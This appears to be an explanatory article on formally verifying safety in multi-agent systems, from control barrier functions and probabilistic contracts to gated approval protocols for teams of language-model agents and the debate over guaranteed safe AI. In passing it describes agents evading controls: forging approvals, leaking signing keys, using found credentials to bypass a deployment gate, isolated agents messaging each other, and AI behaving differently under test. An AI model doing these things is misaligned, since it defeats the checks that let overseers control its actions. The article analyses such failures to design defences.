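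*Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) likewise defines a team as safe exactly when every agent's neighbourhood is safe. This makes the check smaller, but it must still cover every possible neighbourhood. The linear bounds that help verify ordinary neural networks can also help here. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies them to neural control barrier functions.

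Wei and colleagues use a polynomial barrier function, rather than a neural network, for agents with linear dynamics and fixed linear control rules. A program proves the condition by writing a suitable expression as a sum of squares, which can't be negative anywhere. The proof covers all states in S, all disturbances up to a set size, and all errors up to a threshold in each agent's estimate of the global state. An agent can therefore disconnect from the network to save energy, as long as it reconnects before its error could exceed the threshold. This is a fully checked multi-agent certificate, but it doesn't cover learned policies.

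### Supermartingales as learned variants

Random disturbances make an ordinary variant impractical, because a gust of wind can push a robot away from its goal at any step. A supermartingale, by contrast, only has to avoid increasing on average. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, use a version that must decrease on average. They train a policy together with a function V for tasks in which an agent must reach a target without entering unsafe states. The conditions are:

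- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every initial state.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state, for some λ > 1.
- In every state outside the target where V ≤ λ, the expected value of V after the next step is lower by at least a fixed amount ε > 0.

The agent can't wander forever, because V would eventually have a negative average. The average also never rises above 1, so the agent has at most a 1/λ probability of entering a state where V is at least λ. It therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ.

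Žikelić and colleagues prove a better bound that accounts for the minimum number of steps V takes to reach λ. If V falls by 1% per step on average and takes at least 198 steps to rise from 1 to λ = 100, the guarantee improves from 99% to about 99.86%.

The last condition covers infinitely many states, but a finite check is possible if the functions can't change too quickly. For example, suppose the expected decrease varies by at most 5 per unit of distance, and every state lies within 0.01 of a grid point. If the decrease exceeds ε by at least 0.05 at every grid point, it is at least ε everywhere. In a 3 × 3 square, a grid spacing of 0.01 gives about 90,000 points. For two agents in such a square, the joint grid has about 8.1 billion points, so the check quickly becomes impractical for a team.

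The experiment used a single agent that had to cross a building with nine rooms. The training procedure found no guarantee for one policy that covered the whole route. Žikelić and colleagues then divided the task into shorter routes between rooms and trained a policy and a supermartingale for each. The best verified route combines three policies:

0.723 × 0.615 × 0.745 ≈ 0.33

The guarantees can be multiplied even if the policies are not independent, because each guarantee holds from every state in its policy's starting region, and the previous policy succeeds only if it ends in that region. The resulting lower bound is loose, since none of the plotted runs hit a wall, but it is valid for the model with its assumed disturbances.

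### Contracts with success probabilities

Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, also multiply success probabilities, but they estimate those probabilities from test runs. They describe a team's task as an automaton whose events are subtasks. In their main example, a king, a knight and a rook press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. The team may have to press the yellow plate twice. The first time, only the knight can reach it, by jumping over walls. The second time, the rook presses it while the knight holds down the blue plate. The paper treats the two presses as separate events so that different agents can perform them.

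For each event, they construct a small automaton with three states:

- armed, if the team may need the event later
- active, if the event can occur now
- resolved, if the team can no longer need it.

Together, these automata provably behave exactly like the original one if the original is deterministic and has a single end state, and if every state is reachable and can lead to that end state. The proof uses the fact that every unfinished state has an active event that is active in no other state. The combined automata therefore always determine the team's current state.

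This gives a decomposition without a search, but agents have to observe each other's events. In the earlier example where exactly one of two carts, A and B, should move, the automaton for B's move is resolved as soon as A moves, so B has to observe A's move.

A contract sets a time limit and a minimum success probability for each event, and specifies how the team chooses the next one. An agent's success probability is the lowest over all states in which the subtask can start. If two groups of policies satisfy contracts for different events, and the same agents don't have to be in two places at once, the combined policies satisfy the combined contract. This follows directly, because each requirement concerns only one event. For five subtasks in a row, each with a success probability of at least 0.99, the team succeeds with probability at least

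0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

To reach 0.99 for the whole sequence, each subtask would need about 0.998.

The calculation has to use each subtask's lowest success probability, not its average. Suppose a subtask can start in 100 states, and its policy always succeeds from 99 of them and always fails from the other one. Its average is 0.99. If the previous agent always finishes in the state where the policy fails, the team always fails, even though multiplying the averages gives 0.951.

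Klukas and Neary estimate each success probability from 128 test runs with sampled starting states. They note that these estimates are not certified lower bounds for the worst starting state. The average success probability over starting states is also uncertain. If all 128 runs succeed for each of five subtasks, a designer who wants 95% confidence in all five results together can claim a success probability of only about 0.965 for each subtask and 0.84 for the sequence. Claiming 0.99 for each would take about 460 runs per subtask without a failure.

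The contracts do help assign work. In the chess example, the king pressed the yellow plate in only 1% of test runs and reached the throne in 55%. The algorithm switched to another route and gave some of the king's subtasks to the knight. The final estimates for the six events on this route multiply to about 0.96. Klukas and Neary report one complete run through the maze.

On three other tasks, Klukas and Neary trained five teams per task and gave each team 50 final test runs, all of which succeeded. For a single team, 50 successes rule out only failure rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence. Training was 7 to 11 times faster than with the comparison methods, but those methods also used a different learning algorithm, so the speedup may not come from the contracts.

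Klukas and Neary acknowledge further limits to the method. The team carries out only one subtask at a time, and agents without a current subtask must not interfere. In the chess example, idle agents can't block others because several pieces may share a square. On the one-lane bridge, a cart that stops halfway across would violate the non-interference assumption. The faults in the bridge and swarm examples came from agents acting at the same time, which this method avoids. The experiments used policies stored as tables, so they don't show how well the method works with neural networks.

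### Agents that act at the same time

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, do allow agents to act in parallel. Each agent learns its policy in a game against neighbours that behave as badly as their own specifications allow. Let v₁ and v₂ be the success probabilities of two agents in these games. Kazemi and colleagues prove that

P(both specifications hold) ≥ v₁ × v₂

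The probabilities multiply because, given the current states and actions, the random effects on the two agents are independent. Each agent must also be able to observe its neighbours' progress on their specifications.

This bound weakens as the team grows. In one case study, nine traffic lights must each keep their queues to at most 20 cars for 100 steps. If each light succeeds with probability 0.99 when its neighbours behave as badly as possible, the bound for the network is about 0.91. With the same probability for each room, the bound for the 16 heated rooms in another case study would be about 0.85.

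The theorem requires the exact values of v₁ and v₂, but a learning algorithm produces only estimates. Kazemi and colleagues therefore ran 1,000 simulations for each stage of training in the heating and traffic examples. The simulated neighbours followed their trained policies rather than the worst behaviour that their specifications allow. The measured success rates are for particular teams and don't establish the bound for other neighbours.

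A designer who knows the exact model doesn't need estimates. In *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Low and colleagues (2024) calculate policies for two agents by linear programming. Each agent must meet its own specification with a set probability and assumes that the other will do the same. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case joint reward across all partner policies that meet this assumption. In their models, neither agent affects the other's movements, so the probability that both meet their specifications is again the product of the separate probabilities. But each specification concerns only one agent's run, so the designer can't directly specify that two carts must never share the bridge, and would have to give the carts separate times to cross.

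## Does any of this apply to teams of language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as sending a message or calling a tool. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's next prompt. A team of such agents already has much of what a refinement proof requires. The state consists of messages, files and permissions, the actions are messages and tool calls, and the software can check a guard before it carries out a tool call.

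Tasks given to teams of language-model agents usually have no specification of the right answer. If a user asks a team to make a website easier to use, for example, nobody can write the set of acceptable results as a formula.

A proof about the model itself is also missing. The envelope obligation would have to hold for every prompt, and no current method appears to prove any useful property of a large language model over all prompts. Prompts are easy to define (any sequence of tokens up to a maximum length), but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens. A solver's bounds would have to cover every prompt for a network with billions of parameters, whereas the largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million.

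The software around a language model can guarantee some properties of its output, such as format, and these guarantees would hold for any model. The software that picks the next token can exclude every token that would break a required format, so the output is well formed whatever the prompt. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies a similar idea to the order of tool calls, enforcing the rules while the model generates the calls. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) surveys security in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. It recommends this approach in general, verifying an envelope around the model because the model can't be fully verified like code.

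### A coder, a reviewer and a deployer

Suppose three agents maintain a website. One writes changes, one reviews them and one deploys them. The requirement is that no change goes live unless an agent other than its author has approved it.

The specification has two variables, both empty at the start. *Approved* is a set of pairs (a, c), meaning that agent a has approved change c, and *deployed* is a set of changes. There are two kinds of action:

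- *approve(a, c)* has the guard a ≠ author(c), and its effect is to add (a, c) to *approved*.
- *deploy(c)* has the guard that *approved* contains a pair (a, c) for some agent a, and its effect is to add c to *deployed*.

The requirement is the invariant

c ∈ deployed ⇒ ∃a. a ≠ author(c) ∧ (a, c) ∈ approved

It holds at the start, *approve* adds only permitted pairs and removes none, and *deploy* adds a change only if such a pair exists.

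The refined design adds two ordinary programs, a signing service and a gate. When agent a asks to approve change c, the service checks that a is not the author of c and issues a signature for the pair (a, c). The gate deploys c only if it receives a valid signature for c and an agent other than the author. As with a shield, each model is treated as an arbitrary chooser, which may at any time send any message and call any tool it has access to, with any arguments. For example, the coder may send a false message that the reviewer has approved a change, and the deployer may act on it.

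The retrieve relation defines *approved* as the set of pairs for which the service has issued a signature. It also needs the invariant that every valid signature came from the service. If the gate accepts a signature on c, the invariant guarantees a matching pair in *approved*, so the abstract *deploy(c)* is enabled too. Both actions add c to *deployed*. Conversations and rejected requests change neither variable, so they are stuttering steps. The argument does not depend on what the models compute, so it still holds if a malicious web page takes control of all three models.

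As with the swarm, attempting the proof reveals what the design needs:

- The reviewer must not hold its own signing key. An arbitrary chooser could send the key to the coder, which could then approve its own changes.
- The repository must record who wrote a change. If the coder could name the deployer as the author, its own signature would count as another agent's.
- The signature must cover the content of the change. If it covers only the name of a branch, the coder can replace the content after the review, which is the look-then-drive fault again.

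*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) deals with a related problem, in which an approval is valid when an agent receives it but not when the action takes effect. The proposed system checks the approval at the moment of the action and accepts each approval only once. The proof assistant Lean checked the model, but not whether the approval service records its decisions correctly or whether the cryptography works. The proof also assumes that whoever issues approvals is honest.

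The design so far satisfies only the safety obligations. Convergence fails because the agents can talk forever without deploying anything. In the bridge example, the shield could force a crossing, but a gate that deployed a change without approval would violate the requirement. The designer could instead revise the specification to allow changes to be abandoned, and have the gate abandon a change after a fixed number of steps. Every change would then eventually be deployed or abandoned, but a team that abandoned every change would also meet the specification.

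### Why correctness doesn't follow

"Deployed changes are correct" is not provable in this model, because some runs violate it. In one such run, the coder writes a change that charges every customer twice, the reviewer approves it, and the deployer sends it to the gate with the signature, and every step satisfies its guard. Adding nine more reviewers doesn't help, since all ten may approve.

To exclude this run, the designer would have to prove that the reviewer approves only correct changes. That proof would need a definition of "correct" and would have to cover every possible input to a language model. Designers usually measure error rates instead. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, both will miss the same fault 1% of the time. But two copies of the same model will probably miss many of the same faults, even though they have different names in the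 specification and so count as different agents.

Where a definition exists, the gate can enforce it. For example, it can accept a change to a payment system only with a machine-checked proof that transfers never alter the total amount of money. The coder may be as unreliable as before, because a small trusted program checks the proof. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses this division of labour for single actions. The model proposes an action, and a small runtime checks a condition before carrying it out and another afterwards. (For an email, the second check comes too late.)

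### Proofs about the protocol

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) comes closest to refining a global description into programs for individual agents. The designer writes one workflow for the whole team, and an algorithm derives each agent's program from it. Calls to models, tools and people are treated as opaque functions that may return any value of the right type.

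Each choice in the workflow belongs to one agent, and the derived programs have that agent send its choice to other agents. Without these messages, an agent may not know what to wait for. In one example, a planner can ask a reviewer to examine a plan while another agent carries it out. If the orchestrator processes whatever arrives first, it may take the result before the review and be unable to finish correctly. When it requests a review, the planner therefore tells the orchestrator to expect one.

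Bollig and colleagues prove that the derived programs match the workflow and never deadlock, and Lean has checked all their results. A language model can write the workflow while the system is running, because the guarantee holds for every well-typed workflow. If the workflow puts a human approval before an action, the agents' programs preserve this order, but the designer has to include the approval and place it there. In the example above, the plan may start running before the reviewer has read it.

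*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses model checking instead. A language model writes a coordination protocol in PlusCal, a notation that translates into TLA+, and each decision by an agent becomes a choice between branches. The model checker TLC explores every branch and every order of steps, with a limit on the number of waiting messages. If TLC finds a deadlock, the language model receives the run that led to it and repairs the protocol.

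They tested this on 48 tasks with three to seven agents. TLC accepted 62.5% of the protocols on the first attempt and the rest after at most four repairs. Each check took less than a minute. In one task with seven agents, a central agent stopped before another had finished its revisions, which left three more agents waiting. Two repairs removed the fault, and TLC then found no violation in 7.7 million states.

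Teams using verified protocols still got stuck in 14.1% of runs, in either deadlock or livelock (activity without progress), compared with 31.1% for unverified protocols. TLC doesn't check for livelock, but it had ruled out deadlock in every verified protocol. The main gap is that the agents receive the protocol in their prompts and may not follow it. A monitor blocks messages on undeclared channels but doesn't enforce the order of steps. In a separate comparison, 8.8% of monitored runs deadlocked, which Xia and colleagues attribute to agents departing from this order. The running team therefore doesn't refine the verified protocol, which is its abstract system. Xia and colleagues suggest that the monitor also track each agent's position in the protocol.

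*Concordat* (2026) does enforce the order. A protocol is a finite set of states with the actions allowed in each, and the software rejects any other action and leaves the state unchanged. Before a protocol can run, the software checks that every state can reach a final state. As with the cleaning robots, this shows only that the goal stays reachable. For example, if failed tests send a change back to the coder, the tests can keep failing and the protocol may never finish.

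For protocols that use cryptography, the proof also has to cover an attacker. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) uses Tamarin, a tool that models an attacker who can intercept, replay and alter messages on public channels, with any number of sessions running at once. Tamarin treats the cryptography as perfect, much as we assume that every valid signature came from the signing service.

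### Checks of single messages

A message checker can confirm that a message obeys the protocol's rules at that point in the exchange, while a proof about the protocol shows what follows if every message obeys them. The checker would find nothing wrong if two agents were each waiting for the other, because neither would be sending messages.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents from different organisations delegate tasks and negotiate, but it doesn't ensure that the result is efficient or fair. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) add a program that checks each message before delivery, for example to verify that an offer has the right turn number and doesn't allocate more than is available. They describe this as much lighter than model checking, since it proves nothing about the whole set of possible negotiations.

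In the first task, two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. Each agent values one good at 2 per unit and the other at 1, and their preferences are opposite. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300, an efficiency of 0.75. The table shows the average efficiency of successful negotiations, with the standard deviation in brackets. Each cell had 30 trials.

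| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.753 (0.102) | 0.758 (0.152) | 0.782 (0.083) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.761 (0.093) | 0.835 (0.066) | 0.828 (0.058) |

With a fixed format, every negotiation ended in agreement. Albayaydh and Zhao mainly claim that the checks made results less variable for both models. The evidence is good for the smaller model, but the difference for Llama 4 Scout is so small that it could be due to chance. The smaller model also did little better on average than an even split. The checks can't prevent this, because an even split breaks no rule and the checker has no information about what the agents value.

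The second task was an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain by bidding more or less than its true valuation. The bidder with the highest valuation, 90, won all 30 auctions with each model. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. Truthful bidding is provably in a bidder's interest, but that doesn't guarantee that a language model will bid truthfully. Checking messages couldn't enforce truthful bidding either, because a bid of 85 looks the same whether the valuation is 85 or 90.

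In the third task, three agents had to agree on how to share five jobs, and only 1 of 24 trials succeeded. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the difficulty of the task and a mistake in their setup both contributed. Both models are small by current standards, so we can infer little from these figures about how stronger agents would perform.

Some harmful behaviour is visible only across several messages. For example, an agent may be allowed to read customer records and to send emails, but not to email the records to a stranger. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that most existing defences apply rules to single tool calls. It instead checks recorded sequences of calls against formulas in a temporal logic that can refer to data. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) supervises agents with assume-guarantee contracts, which can also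 require follow-up actions, such as closing every account an agent opens for testing. Such a requirement is a liveness property, so a monitor needs a deadline to enforce it.

### Channels outside the model

The proof about the website assumes that the gate is the only way to deploy a change. If the coder finds the server's password in a configuration file, it can deploy changes without going through the gate. The proof remains valid for the formal model, but the real system no longer meets the requirement. Every result in this section depends on this closed-system assumption. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves its guarantees for any agent behaviour, including that of a language model under an attacker's control, but only for effects that are in the formal model and pass through the enforcement software. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses a solver to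 block unsafe actions and proves by induction that the system stays safe, assuming that permitted actions have no side effects outside the formal model.

Unmodelled communication between agents matters for some requirements but not others. The website proof already allows the coder to tell the reviewer anything, so a secret channel between them can't lead to a deployment without approval. But such a channel would undermine a requirement that two reviewers judge a change independently, or that one agent never learn a customer's address. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had messaged one another.

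A designer therefore has to look for every way an agent could affect the variables in the requirement, and either block it or add it to the model. For the website, this means at least that only the gate has the server's credentials. A proof about the model cannot show that the designer has found every way, because that depends on the real system.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees, because testing can miss serious failures and a system might behave differently if it recognises a test. The paper proposes three components: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. In these terms, the website's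 gate has a very small world model and a one-line specification.

They acknowledge that broader specifications are much harder. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world and on what counts as harm, which is disputed in some cases. A rule that the chatbot must never give advice it believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that such proofs won't provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. The main objections are:

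- Proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers verified the software of the Perseverance Mars lander, but this did not guarantee a safe landing.
- The most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus harms people, one would have to simulate a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell.
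- Even with a good model, nobody could measure the initial state of a body or brain precisely enough.
- AI may help with finding proofs, but there is little evidence that it will soon help with models and measurements.
- A user can't tell whether the machine in front of them, or the chatbot at the other end of a connection, is the one that the proof describes.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection about complexity and reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, such as a maximum probability of error per step. But as with the drones' decision trees, these errors add up over a run. If the maximum is 0.1% per step, the guaranteed probability of a run without errors falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. But a model can be good enough to find one plan that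 works without being good enough to rule out every harmful one. Their strongest reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

A commenter on Dickson's post objected that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the proposals make, since proving that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. Dickson also criticised a paper by Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark. Omohundro replied in the LessWrong discussion of the post that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. His aim is to secure software, hardware and cryptography against attacks by AI. An untrusted AI could also supply designs with proofs for a trusted program to check.

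Another participant accepted that a proof can show that a program does what its designer wants, but asked how anyone could prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of harmless-looking requests. The specification would have to describe everything that could go wrong elsewhere. Others noted that a hostile AI might build its own infrastructure outside the protected systems.

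Much of the disagreement is about which properties matter. Dickson accepts that verification can remove faults inside software, which would include violations of "no deployment without approval". "No deployed change ever harms anyone" is open to all of Dickson's objections, and Omohundro's reply doesn't show how to specify it. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly supports verified software, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work. Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, hopes to go further by extracting the algorithm a network has learned, rewriting it as ordinary code and proving the code correct. His example, which he calls a toy, is a network that adds numbers.

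*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million project funded by the British government research agency ARIA, is a large attempt to put the programme into practice. It originally planned to demonstrate AI with safety guarantees in physical systems and to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind verified gatekeepers. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced a change of direction because AI had advanced faster than expected. The project's director, Nora Ammann, explained in *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis* (May 2026) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The project moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, and cancelled a planned funding call for physical applications. Its first applications are now in cybersecurity.

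This brings the programme closer to what Dickson considered feasible, although ARIA's stated reason is the pace of AI progress, not the difficulty of modelling the world. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, people will have to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions. The thesis also lists Dickson's last objection among its open problems: someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it describes the system in use. The programme runs until the end of 2027.
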